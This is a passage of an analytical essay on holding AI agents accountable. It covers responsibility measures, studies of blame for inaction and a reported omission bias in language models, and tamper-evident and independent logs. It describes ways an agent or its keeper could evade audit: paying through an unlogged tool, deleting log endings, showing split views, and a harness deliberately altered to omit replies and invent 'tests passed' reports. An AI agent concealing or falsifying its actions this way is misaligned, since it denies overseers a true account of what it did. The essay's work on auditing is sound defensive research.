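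Under the first equation, no change is needed, so k = 0 and each silence has degree 1. Under the second equation, the first agent's silence makes a difference only if the second agent reports. In that case, the loss happens if the first agent stays silent but not if it reports, so its silence is a cause. Changing the second agent's silence to a report counts as one change, so k = 1 and the degree is 1/2. By symmetry, the second agent's silence also has degree 1/2.

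Their example is an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If he wins 6–5, each of the six who voted for him has degree 1. The same arithmetic applies to eleven monitoring agents that raise an alarm by majority vote. If all eleven stay silent, each has degree 1/6. With 1,001 silent agents, each would have degree 1/501. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) cites evidence that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

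The measure is coarse. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), which applies it to several agents acting over time, points out that it ignores how many contingencies a cause has. Suppose that stopping a payment requires reports from agent 1 and at least one of five other agents, and none of the six reports. Agent 1's report would have stopped the payment if any of the other five had reported, while a report from one of those five would have stopped it only if agent 1 had reported too. The measure gives all six agents 1/2, although agent 1 looks more important.

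The definition of cause is also open to revision. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) changed it to hold the other variables at their actual values. With this change, the cause under the second equation is the two silences together, and each silence is only part of it.

The choice of model can matter more than the choice of definition. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the structural approach with the legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test, which asks whether something was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. Under the second equation, each silence passes the NESS test because a duplicate plus one silence is enough for the loss. But a court must first decide which equation describes the finance department, and neither test can settle that.

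The second equation also fits a single agent whose reports go to a dead address. Let R2 now mean "the address works". The agent stayed silent and the address was dead, so the silence still gets degree 1/2, although a report would never have arrived. Many people would hesitate to hold the agent responsible for the loss. *Causation and Responsibility for Omissions* discusses a general form of this puzzle, in which people can seem responsible for the result of an action even if they could not have prevented that result, but don't seem responsible in similar cases of omission. The paper argues that a causal difference between actions and omissions does not explain this. For the accounts agent, the plainest explanation is that it could have tried to report but had no opportunity to deliver a report.

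### What each agent could expect

Degree of responsibility assumes the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern define degree of blame as the degree of responsibility an agent could expect for its choice, given what it believed beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets, and none knows which. That marksman has degree of responsibility 1 and the others 0, but if each thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has degree of blame 1/10.

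This can reverse the order of the two invoice cases. Suppose each agent has seen the duplicate and is 90% sure that the other will report it. If one report is enough, there is a 10% chance that its own silence will be decisive, so its blame is 0.1. If both reports are needed, there is a 90% chance that its silence alone will make the attempt fail (degree 1) and a 10% chance that both stay silent (degree 1/2), so its blame is 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. Relying on a colleague is therefore a fair excuse only when one report is enough.

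The 90% confidence has to be reasonable, though. Chockler and Halpern allow blame to depend on what the agent should have believed, as when a doctor ought to have known about a drug's side effects. If both agents run on the same model, whatever made one miss or ignore the duplicate will often affect the other, which makes 90% confidence hard to justify.

### Gaps and diffusion

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use a stricter definition of responsibility, under which an agent is responsible for a bad outcome only if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the other agents did. If no agent had such an action, there is a responsibility gap. If more than one agent had one, responsibility is diffuse, and each can blame the others.

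The invoice cases match two of their examples. In the first, two factories pollute a river, and the fish die only if both do so. Either factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, so responsibility is diffuse, as it is in the invoice case where one report would have been enough. In the second, which describes many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if a board and the governor both support it. If both refuse, neither alone could have guaranteed the prisoner's life, so there is a gap in responsibility, as there is in the invoice case where both reports were needed.

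They also mention a "seeing-to-it" notion from stit logic, which asks whether an agent's choice guaranteed the bad outcome. If the two accounts agents act independently, the measures give these results:

| Measure | One report was enough | Both reports were needed |
|---|---|---|
| Silence passes the but-for test | Both agents | Neither |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| Could have guaranteed prevention | Both agents | Neither |
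| Silence guaranteed the loss | Neither | Both agents |

Whether the second column has a gap therefore depends on the definition. Courts have long relaxed the but-for test when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm, as when two fires merge before reaching a house, so they would be unlikely to excuse both agents' operators on this ground.

A responsibility gap may close when agents act in sequence and each sees the earlier choices. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires a woman and a man in the same colour. They choose costumes independently, turn up in red, white and blue, and are disqualified. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so none is responsible. If Ann chooses first, either man can match her, so both are responsible for a failure. If the men choose first, Ann can always match one of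 them, so she alone is responsible. This is an argument for ending a chain of agents with one that can repair what the others missed.

Having agents act in sequence does not always help. If the clemency board refuses first, the governor can no longer save the prisoner, and the board could not have been sure that the governor would agree. No order can remove diffusion that exists when agents act simultaneously, because an agent that could guarantee prevention without seeing the others' choices can still do so after seeing them.

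Checking a large system for these faults is hard. Two agents with two choices each have four combinations of choices, while fifty such agents have about a quadrillion. Jiang and Naumov prove that when a formula describes the system, deciding whether it is free of diffusion is Π₂-complete and deciding whether it is free of gaps is Π₃-complete. Computer scientists expect no efficient general method for either problem.

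### The Accountability Horizon

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) claims that above a certain level of autonomy, no acceptable division of responsibility exists. Its theorem covers groups of humans and AI agents with at least one feedback loop that includes both, but not one-way chains. For example, a diagnostic model might advise a treatment model, which advises a physician, whose decisions feed back into the diagnostic model.

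They measure two kinds of autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1. Executive autonomy is the probability that an agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy is the share of the information in its beliefs that the supervisor's beliefs do not reveal. They multiply the two for each AI agent in a mixed loop and call the lowest product Λ. The proof makes three further assumptions:

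- Each AI agent's behaviour is a mixture of a human-aligned part and an autonomous part.
- An agent can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if it has some causal effect on it.
- Feedback dies down, so that each loop settles into a single equilibrium.

A legitimate division of responsibility must satisfy four axioms. Only agents with a causal effect on an outcome get a share. No agent's share exceeds the probability of the outcome given its action and what it knew. At least one share reaches a fixed minimum. The shares add up to 1.

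Let n be the number of participants in the smallest mixed loop. By the theorem, no division satisfies all four axioms for every type of outcome if Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n. The proof uses an outcome that only members of the loop can affect, so only they can have shares. By a lemma, none of them can foresee it with a probability above 1 − Λ, so their shares total at most n(1 − Λ). This total is less than 1 when Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n, which contradicts the last axiom.

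For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.667. Tibebu and Shemtaga's hypothetical trading system has a Λ of 0.621, just below it. Raising Λ to 0.700 leaves a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. They also generated 3,000 random systems, all of which behaved as predicted. They say this tests only the model's internal consistency, not whether it fits real deployments.

The lemma looks wrong as stated. Suppose there are only two outcomes, harm and no harm, and only members of the loop can affect which one occurs. The lemma then limits the probability of each to 1 − Λ. But the two probabilities must add up to 1, which is impossible if Λ exceeds 1/2, and the threshold is never below 1/2.

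The second axiom causes trouble even without AI. If a driver runs a red light knowing there is a 5% chance of a crash, he can bear at most 5% of the responsibility for it. Most accidents would then leave responsibility unassigned at any level of autonomy. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that legitimate divisions exist below the threshold, but they avoid this problem only by adding a condition that the agents' probabilities of foresight total at least 1.

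Omissions are also hard to assess because the model measures an agent's causal effect by comparing its action with a baseline action. If the baseline is doing nothing, silence has no effect, so the first axiom exempts every silent agent. Using reporting as the baseline requires first deciding that the agent should have reported.

Even if the proof were repaired, it would apply only to dividing a fixed total among individuals. Chockler and Halpern's degrees need not add up to 1, so two silent agents can each have degree 1. Joint and several liability likewise lets a victim recover the full loss from any one of several wrongdoers. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite that doctrine as a precedent for collective accountability and accept that the impossibility no longer holds if the group as a whole can bear responsibility.

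### Blame for machines that do not intervene

*Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people judge inaction differently when the agent is a robot. In two online experiments with 316 participants in total, a runaway train in a mine was about to kill four people, and a repairman or a repair robot could divert it onto a track where it would kill one person. Participants expected the robot, more than the human, to divert the train, and they blamed it more than the human for doing nothing. They blamed the human more for diverting the train than for leaving it alone.

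Malle and colleagues found the pattern again in 2016, but only when the robot was pictured as mechanical rather than humanoid. *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (Malle and colleagues, 2025) narrowed the finding with a much larger set of 13 studies and 7,670 participants. People held humans and robots to broadly similar norms, and the robust difference in blame was that they blamed humans less than robots for inaction. This may be because people sympathise with a human who faces an impossible choice, but the evidence for that explanation was mixed.

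All of these studies involve sacrificing one person to save several. Reporting an invoice requires no such sacrifice, so people may have less sympathy for a human bookkeeper who fails to do it, and the gap between how they judge her and the software may be smaller. Still, the results suggest that "the system took no action" will be a weak public defence when the system could have prevented a serious harm.

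### Language models that prefer inaction

Language models may favor inaction more than people do, the opposite of what people expect of robots. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) gave models and a representative American sample of 285 people the same 22 dilemmas. Where breaking a moral rule would have produced the better outcome, the models endorsed inaction more often than the people did. This preference, which psychologists call omission bias, appeared again in a second study with 474 people and in a third, with 491, that used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

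Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. People did not show this bias. A comparison of models with and without the additional training that turns them into chatbots suggested that this training probably caused both biases.

The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024. Several generations have followed, so the measured size of the bias is out of date, and current agents need their own tests. Those tests should include the rewording, because a model that habitually answers "no" can look restrained. If an agent refuses to pay an unlisted supplier when asked "Should this go out?" but lets the payment through when asked "Should this be stopped?", the supplier's absence from the approved list did not cause the refusal.

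## What can a tamper-evident log prove about an action it does not contain?

The accounts agent's log for March shows no payment to an unlisted supplier. Before relying on this, an auditor has to consider that someone may have deleted such an entry, or that she may be seeing only part of the log. A tamper-evident log is designed to let readers detect later changes to its entries. With most techniques for building one, it is harder to show that an entry is absent than to show that it is present.

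### Hash chains, Merkle trees and checkpoints

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters the entry for 3 March, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next entry. Correcting that copy changes the next entry's hash too, so they have to rewrite every later entry. An auditor who noted the final hash on 31 March will see that it has changed. Checking that a single entry belongs to the chain is slow, because it means recomputing every hash from that entry to the end.

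A Merkle tree makes this check much faster. A program hashes each entry to make a leaf, then hashes the leaves in pairs, and the results in pairs, until one hash remains, the root. Changing any entry changes the root. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies such a tree for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. This version works for any number of entries, and it adds one byte before each entry it hashes and a different byte before each pair, so that nobody can present one as the other.

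Suppose a log has eight entries and the auditor wants to check that it contains the fourth. The log keeper (whoever runs the log, here the company through its harness) sends her the entry and three hashes: those of leaf 3, the node above leaves 1 and 2, and the node above leaves 5 to 8. She hashes the entry, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and compares the final hash with the root. This is an inclusion proof. Doubling the length of the log adds one hash, and *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* gives the general figure as log₂ N hashes for N records. An inclusion proof for a log of a million entries therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with the common SHA-256 function.

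The log keeper periodically signs a checkpoint containing the log's current size and root. The signature stops the keeper from later denying that it vouched for that version. A reader with two checkpoints can ask for a consistency proof, a list of hashes showing that the older log is the beginning of the newer one. Laurie and colleagues give a bound on the proof's length, which works out to at most 21 hashes for a million entries.

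### Why order of time is a problem

The log's keeper can show that payment 37 is in the log with one inclusion proof, but has no comparable proof that it is absent. Entries are in the order the harness wrote them, so payment 37 could be anywhere, and the auditor has to check every entry. *Verifiable Data Structures* (Eijdenberg, Laurie and Cutter, 2015) rates proof of non-inclusion in this kind of log as "Impractical".

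A search by the keeper doesn't solve the problem either, because each receipt it returns can pass every check even when others are left out. *Notarized Agents* (2026), a proposal for signed receipts of agents' actions, points out that a keeper can return ten receipts when twenty match the request.

The simplest remedy, and probably the best one for the accounts office, is to download the whole log, rebuild the root and search the entries directly. Three thousand entries of 500 bytes each come to 1.5 MB, and the auditor doesn't have to trust anyone else's search. Non-inclusion proofs become useful when the log is very large, or when the auditor isn't allowed to see the other entries because they belong to other customers.

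### Proving absence with sorted leaves

Suppose the keeper builds a Merkle tree from eight payment numbers in ascending order:

5, 12, 18, 31, 42, 56, 63, 77

If payment 37 were in the tree, it would have to stand between 31 and 42. The keeper proves that it is absent by showing that these two are neighbours:

| Leaf shown | Position | Hashes sent with it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 4 | Leaf 18, the node above 5 and 12, the node above 42 to 77 |
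| 42 | 5 | Leaf 56, the node above 63 and 77, the node above 5 to 31 |

The auditor checks both inclusion proofs against the root. She also learns the positions of the two leaves from the order, left or right, in which she combines the hashes at each step. Since positions 4 and 5 are adjacent, no leaf for payment 37 can lie between them. The keeper would need only the first leaf to show that payment 3 is absent, or only the last leaf for payment 90.

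Two of the six hashes are redundant, because the auditor can compute the node above 42 to 77 from the proof for 42, and the node above 5 to 31 from the proof for 31. For a million entries, the proof for each leaf needs 20 hashes, so the full proof has 40, or 38 without the redundant pair, which is about 1.2 kB. Downloading all the entries, at 500 bytes each, would take 500 MB.

*A BUD You Can Count On* (2026) proves that a false proof of absence would require finding two different inputs with the same hash, which is not feasible in practice. But this result assumes that the list behind the root is in order. *Why you should probably never sort your Merkle tree's leaves* (2023) shows that a false proof is possible when it isn't. For example, a dishonest keeper could add payment 37 as a ninth leaf, after 77. Leaves 31 and 42 would still be neighbours, so the auditor would accept that there is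 no payment 37. The keeper could also use the same root to prove to the supplier that the log contains the payment.

Paul Kocher used a sorted list in 1998 to show that certificates had not been revoked, and Ahto Buldas, Peeter Laud and Helger Lipmaa pointed out this attack two years later. One repair is to store in each node the smallest and largest numbers beneath it. If the keeper labels the ninth leaf 37, its true number, the auditor sees 37 to the right of 77 and rejects the proof of absence. If he labels it 78, the proof of absence passes, but he can no longer prove to the supplier that the leaf contains payment 37.

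### Sparse trees

In *Revocation Transparency*, Laurie and Kasper avoid the problem by giving every possible entry a fixed place. A program hashes the payment number to one of 2²⁵⁶ possible results, each with its own leaf. The leaf contains 1 if the payment exists and 0 if it doesn't.

Nobody could compute a tree of this size leaf by leaf. But almost all the leaves are 0, so almost all the nodes just above them have the same value, the hash of two zeros. The same is true at every level. A program can compute each of these default values once, and then only the nodes with a payment beneath them.

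A smaller tree shows how a proof works. Take 128 leaves, numbered from 0 to 127, and put a 1 at each of the eight payment numbers. The path from leaf 37 to the root has seven steps, each with one neighbouring hash:

| Neighbouring leaves | Payments among them |
|---|---|
| 36 | None |
| 38–39 | None |
| 32–35 | None |
| 40–47 | 42 |
| 48–63 | 56, 63 |
| 0–31 | 5, 12, 18, 31 |
| 64–127 | 77 |

The auditor already knows the first three hashes because they are default values, so the keeper sends only the other four. She starts from a 0 at leaf 37, combines it with the seven hashes and arrives at the root. Payment 37 can only be at leaf 37, so the keeper can't hide it elsewhere in the tree.

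In the full-size tree, the path has 256 hashes, and *F-PKI* (2021) puts the proof at 8 kB before compression. Leaving out the default values reduces the average number of hashes to about log₂ of the number of entries, again 20 for a million. The proofs are also fast to generate. *Efficient Sparse Merkle Trees* (Dahlberg, Pulls and Peeters, 2016) reports times under 4 milliseconds for proofs of presence or absence.

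### What the proof of absence is about

A dishonest keeper can leave payment 37 out of the tree altogether, which is easier than misplacing it. Eijdenberg and colleagues therefore pair the sparse tree with an ordinary log that records operations in time order. The tree must match the result of applying those operations in order. Anyone can check this by replaying the log, but they must download all of it. The auditor can rely on the short proof only if somebody has done this full check.

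The keeper could also remove payment 37 from the tree, give the auditor her proof, and put the payment back. Laurie and Kasper describe the same trick with a revoked certificate. They propose entering every new root of the tree in a public append-only log, where other readers can see the brief removal.

The choice of key is a more practical difficulty. The auditor wants to know whether the agent paid any supplier not on the approved list, and a tree sorted by payment number can't show this. A tree with one leaf for each supplier paid would be better, because she could open every leaf and compare it with the list. Even then, a payment to an unlisted supplier would pass the check if the harness recorded it under a listed supplier's name.

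### Missing endings and conflicting copies

Suppose the agent pays an unlisted supplier at 16:00 on 31 March. The keeper deletes the entry for that payment, along with any others made after noon, and presents the log with the checkpoint he signed at noon. Every hash matches and the signature is valid, because the log is now identical to the one he signed.

Sequence numbers help readers detect entries deleted from the middle of a log. If entry 4,117 is followed by entry 4,119, a reader knows that entry 4,118 is missing. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for logging multi-agent systems, numbers the entries separately for each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents. But numbering can't expose entries missing from the end, since no later number follows them.

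The defence is to send each checkpoint promptly to someone outside the keeper's control. If the auditor receives one every hour, a log missing the 16:00 payment won't match the 17:00 checkpoint. The keeper could still delete the payment at 16:30, before any checkpoint covers it, so the interval between checkpoints limits how long he has to delete an entry unnoticed.

An intruder who takes over the logging program is under the same constraint. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach aim only to protect events logged before the logger turned dishonest, and they add that nobody knows when that happened. If someone takes over the harness on 15 March, an outside checkpoint from the 14th still protects the entries from the first half of the month, but the intruder decides what the log records for the second half.

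A keeper can also present a split view by maintaining two logs, showing the auditor the one without payment 37 and the supplier the one with it. Each log has its own signed checkpoints and passes its own consistency proofs, so neither reader can detect the split alone. If the auditor and supplier compare checkpoints for the same log size and find different roots, they have signed evidence of misconduct.

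Fasllija, in *The Role OF VDRs in the VC Ecosystem*, notes that researchers have documented such incidents in certificate logs. Laurie and colleagues accept that a log could mislead its readers in this way and conclude that the log must be treated as a trusted third party. They mention gossip, in which readers compare checkpoints with each other, but don't specify how to do it.

A more organised version uses witnesses, outside parties who receive each checkpoint and sign it only if it is consistent with the last one they saw. The specification *tlog cosignature* allows a reader to require signatures from a quorum of witnesses before trusting an inclusion proof. transparency.dev also favours witnesses, arguing that gossip does not protect against a compromised system.

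With five witnesses and a quorum of three, the auditor and the supplier may have only one witness in common, and if that witness is dishonest, the keeper can still show them different logs. With a quorum of four, they have at least three in common, so the keeper would need at least three dishonest witnesses. Witnesses compare roots and don't read the entries, so even five honest ones would sign a log that never contained payment 37.

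### The verified negative theorem

*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) combines several of these defences and gives a theorem on what a reader may conclude when a search finds nothing. The system records network events, such as a server failing, for AI agents that diagnose faults. It does not record the agents' own reasoning or steps. But the theorem doesn't depend on who caused an event, so it would also apply to an accounts agent's payments if the payment tool reported to such a system.

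A producer is any piece of software that reports events. Logging software inside or beside it numbers the records, groups them into batches, links each batch to the previous one by its hash, and signs each batch. A collector checks the batches, adds them to storage, and sends checkpoints through a separate channel. When someone queries the records, a program called the range verifier checks them before passing them on.

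A query asks for events that satisfy some condition φ within a period from t₁ to t₂. For the auditor, φ might be "a payment to a supplier not on the approved list" and the period March. He and Yu call the query complete if it meets five conditions:

1. Every producer batch covering the period has a valid signature.
2. The hash chain runs through all the batches without a break.
3. No sequence number is missing.
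4. The reader has the exact definition of the record format. (Each definition is identified by its hash, so nobody can quietly change what a field means.)
5. An independent checkpoint confirms the highest sequence number.

The theorem also refers to an observation profile, Ω, which specifies the participating producers, the record formats, the known blind spots, how records pass on their context, and how far the clocks may be off. If the query is complete and returns nothing, trusted instrumentation under Ω observed and accepted no event satisfying φ between t₁ and t₂.

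Under the five conditions, the reader has every accepted record for the period, unaltered and readable. The query tests each record against φ, so if it finds no match, no accepted record for the period satisfies φ. This works for any φ that the program can evaluate on the records, so the auditor doesn't need a tree sorted by the right key. The verifier must read every record in the period, but it scans about 77 million a second on one processor core.

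The theorem nearly restates its premises, but the premises are useful as a list of what an auditor should check. If one fails, the system returns "gap", "truncated" or "tampered" instead of an empty result, which an auditor could mistake for evidence that the action did not happen.

It also makes clear what the auditor has to trust. The network and storage may be hostile, but she must trust the logging software and its signing key, the collector, the party that signs the checkpoints, the range verifier, and the rules about who may define record formats. In the accounts office, the same company might well run all five. She would then have to trust the company about nearly everything except what happens to the records afterwards.

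He and Yu concede that they can detect a deleted ending only up to the latest checkpoint. Their cost estimate assumes one checkpoint for every 1,024 records, so roughly a thousand of the newest records could disappear unnoticed. An auditor should therefore ask only about periods that ended before the latest checkpoint. The conditions also do not explicitly require that a producer was running throughout the period. The logging software would assign no sequence numbers if it were off for two hours while the payment tool kept working, so none would be missing. Regular "still running" records would expose such a pause.

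### Testing the system

He and Yu altered stored records in 500 trials by flipping bits inside batches, removing records, creating gaps between batches and cutting off the end of the log. The system detected all 500 alterations. This is good evidence that the program works as designed, but the design already implied the result, because hashes, signatures, sequence numbers and checkpoints are meant to detect these attacks.

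They also queried the system 60 times about healthy services while a neighbouring service was failing, and each time it correctly certified that the healthy service had no fault. AI agents using conventional logs wrongly suspected a healthy service 26.7% of the time, sometimes because they mistook lost log entries for silent failures. The models dated from 2024, so current ones may do better. In 30 further trials the experimenters dropped network traffic, and the system never treated the lost records as proof that nothing had happened. It reported a gap in 28 trials and a truncated log in the other two.

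All 500 alterations took place in storage, after the records had reached the log. An auditor would worry more about a payment that never produced a record. The guarantee that He and Yu offer excludes this case, along with compromised producers, dishonest collectors and stolen keys.

Other designs for recording what agents do have the same limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, so it protects the events that reach the recorder but doesn't guarantee that every event does. *NovaFabric* (2026) guarantees only that its records match what it observed crossing the system's boundary, and the reader has to trust the software that captured them. A better hash tree would not remove the limit, and *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) offers a formal proof that integrity does not guarantee completeness.

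### From the log to the world

When the accusation is that a report is missing, the log is more helpful to the party accused of the omission. If the agent did report the duplicate invoice, one inclusion proof of 20 hashes shows that the log has an entry for the report, and a checkpoint held outside the company shows that the entry existed before the deadline. The entry could still be false, but the provider can point to a specific record. The company needs the whole log, or a proof about all of it, to defend the agent against a charge of paying an unlisted supplier.

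With such a proof, the auditor can establish at most claim 2 of the six, that no record shows the action. If she has outside checkpoints and a complete query, she can establish this firmly, without relying on the company's own search or on whoever stores the records. Claim 3, that the action did not happen, also requires the premise that every payment the agent could make would have left a record in this log. If the agent paid through the unlogged browser tool, all five conditions can hold and the query will still come back empty.

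## What does a record kept by someone else add?

If the accounts agent pays an unlisted supplier through its unlogged browser tool, the payment will be missing from the harness's log, even though the log is intact, but it will still appear on the company's bank statement. The statement is an independent record because it comes from the bank, which is outside the control of both the agent and the team that runs it, so neither can keep the payment off it.

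How much such a record settles depends on what the auditor is checking. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* calls a claim auditable only if someone has fixed four things before looking at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The claim "Our agent only pays approved suppliers" specifies no period, list version or records. An auditable version would be "Every payment the agent made in March went to a supplier on the approved list on the day of payment", with the bank's statements and the list's change history as the records.

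### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

For a claim that every action of some type met a policy, there are three possible verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action violated the policy.
- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every action covered by the claim, and each one complied.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the one that is missing.

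If the violation is an absence, such as a missing approval, the log that should contain the approval must be complete for the relevant period. Otherwise, the approval may have been given but not recorded.

The proof that a signed log can't support such a claim uses a simple model. The audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own records and may sign them. It may omit actions but never invents any. Independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

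March could have gone in two ways. In the first history, the agent pays three approved suppliers and logs all three payments. In the second, it also pays an unlisted supplier and leaves that payment out of the log. The claim is true in the first history and false in the second, but the log is identical in both, including every hash. A rule that uses only this log must therefore return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

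Records supplied by the audited party can't prove that an agent made no forbidden payments if it could have made one more without changing any independent record. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't solve this, however good the cryptography, because they cover only the entries that the audited party submits. They can show that those entries are intact, but not that every payment was entered.

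A bank statement would show the extra payment if the agent had made it. With statements for every account and card the agent could use, the auditor can therefore establish claim 3 of the six, that the action did not happen. Claim 4, that the agent had the opportunity, requires another record, such as a log of incoming mail.

The claim that the agent paid no unlisted supplier is much easier to refute than to support. One authenticated payment by the agent to such a supplier refutes it, even if half of the other records are missing. Supporting it requires records that would have shown any such payment, wherever it happened.

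The assumption that the audited party never invents an action is generous, since an agent with a duty to report duplicates could log a report it never sent. The impossibility proof holds without the assumption, because a party that can also invent entries is only harder to check. But if the agent can invent entries, a line in its own log doesn't prove that it did its duty.

### The March emails

*Auditable Claims* works through a hypothetical case. A firm whose agent emails documents claims that a person approves every external email. Its policy, P-7, covers external emails with attachments. Each must fall within a grant, which is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must have approved the grant beforehand. The agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server logs the grants, and a mail gateway logs every delivery and computes the hash of every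 attachment.

| Evidence | What the records contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration only | The agent may email any domain, and its settings include an approval step | Undecidable for the whole month |
| Email tx-19 | A user approved a grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered a matching email at 10:02:15 | Complied |
| Email tx-23 | The gateway delivered it to a press address, but the server's log has no grant | Violated |
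| Email tx-31 | No surviving log contains a grant, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | The gateway delivered it from the agent's account, but the agent's log has no entry and the server's log has no grant | Undecidable |

Email tx-23 alone contradicts the firm's claim, provided that the server's log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued a grant for it. The agent's chat window had logged a confirmation under a user's name, but that doesn't satisfy P-7, which requires a grant from the server. Such confirmations are also weak evidence, because when only the agent records that a person approved something, the same records could exist even if nobody did.

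An auditor who reported a violation for tx-31 would be mistaking a lost record for a missing approval. Losing the log is a separate failing.

The gateway's record is most useful for the fourth email, which is missing from the agent's log even though the log has a valid signature and an unbroken hash chain. The agent may have sent that email outside its logged path, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's record proves that the email went out but not who sent it. If the gateway had also recorded which program connected to it, the auditor could probably have identified the sender.

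A shared account is less of a problem when the second record shows no prohibited actions. If the bank statement shows no payments to unlisted suppliers, the auditor doesn't need to work out which payments the agent made and which the bookkeeper made from the same account.

All three writers in this case work for the same firm, so "independent" means only that they are outside the control of the agent and its team. That may satisfy the firm's own auditor but probably not someone suing the firm. The method is also untested. *Auditable Claims* suggests testing it by planting known violations, deleting some of the records and counting the correct verdicts, but nobody has reported doing this.

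### A harness that writes falsely

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a second record on coding agents. They first looked for existing ones in 16 agent frameworks with public source code, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three kept only a log that the framework itself wrote. A language model read the source code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another vendor agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no such record. People checked a sample of the survey's other findings but not this one.

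The experiments tested five of these harnesses on 14 programming tasks, with at most seven minutes for each. Eight tasks recreated failures from real production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of software bugs. Each harness did each task twice with Claude Sonnet 5 as the model, for a total of 140 runs. Another 140 runs used DeepSeek V4, and 84 used GPT-5.5 on three of the harnesses.

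The second record, called the ledger, covers two things no harness can avoid, calling the model and acting on the computer. A proxy copies every request to the model and every reply, and another process logs every program that starts and every file that changes. A script then compares the ledger with the harness's own record. An entry found only in the ledger means the harness left something out, and an entry found only in the harness's record means it invented or altered something.

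Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to the log of one of the five harnesses, aider, and altered the program to falsify its record of each run. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a paragraph that the model had never produced, reporting that every test passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs, while the ledger exposed the false record in each. Given the proof above, the chain had to verify, because it covers whatever the harness writes, true or not.

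The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several at once, or one with a disallowed argument, SWE-agent rejects the reply without recording either the reply or the rejection. In the GPT-5.5 runs, 37 of 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, affecting 19 of the 28 records.

This gap is especially bad for anyone looking for evidence of restraint. If an agent ordered three forbidden payments in one reply and the harness rejected them because there were three, the record would look as if the agent had never tried to make them.

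### Readers without a ledger

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could notice such problems from the record alone. They made copies of 115 records and altered each copy in one place, by removing, changing or adding an entry. They asked three models and a panel of 20 people to identify the altered records. Three people judged each copy, and the majority's answer counted as the panel's.

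| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Unaltered originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People | 37% | 10% |

In 74% to 91% of runs, the models interpreted the records well enough to correctly name the software fault that the agent had been working on. But when they labelled their own citations, they overstated by 18 to 55 percentage points the share that rested on more than the agent's own words.

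Omissions were the hardest to spot. Asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek doubted honest records more often (11 of 14) than those with a missing reply (8 of 14). Both did better on the invented paragraph, which Claude caught 14 times out of 14 and DeepSeek 11 times. Better models may improve on these numbers, but if an omission produces a record that an honest run could also have produced, the argument about the two histories still applies, and no reader can detect the omission from the record alone.

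### The ledger on unseen records

An auditor has to judge a record she has never seen, using rules written beforehand. In a first test of this kind, on the DeepSeek runs, the ledger comparison reported 109 of 115 alterations. With only the exemptions that Dai and colleagues had named in advance, it also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. Most of these false alarms occurred because the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the proxy can't have recorded it, and the exemptions allowed for this in only one record format. With a longer list of exemptions, false alarms fell to 1 in 115, but Dai and colleagues had written part of that list after reading the same records.

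They therefore fixed all the rules before starting the GPT-5.5 runs. This time the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or altered entries flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The check for omissions flagged 15 of them, but in those SWE-agent really had dropped tool calls. To make sure the rules weren't too lax to flag anything, they compared each of 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different task, and the check flagged every one.

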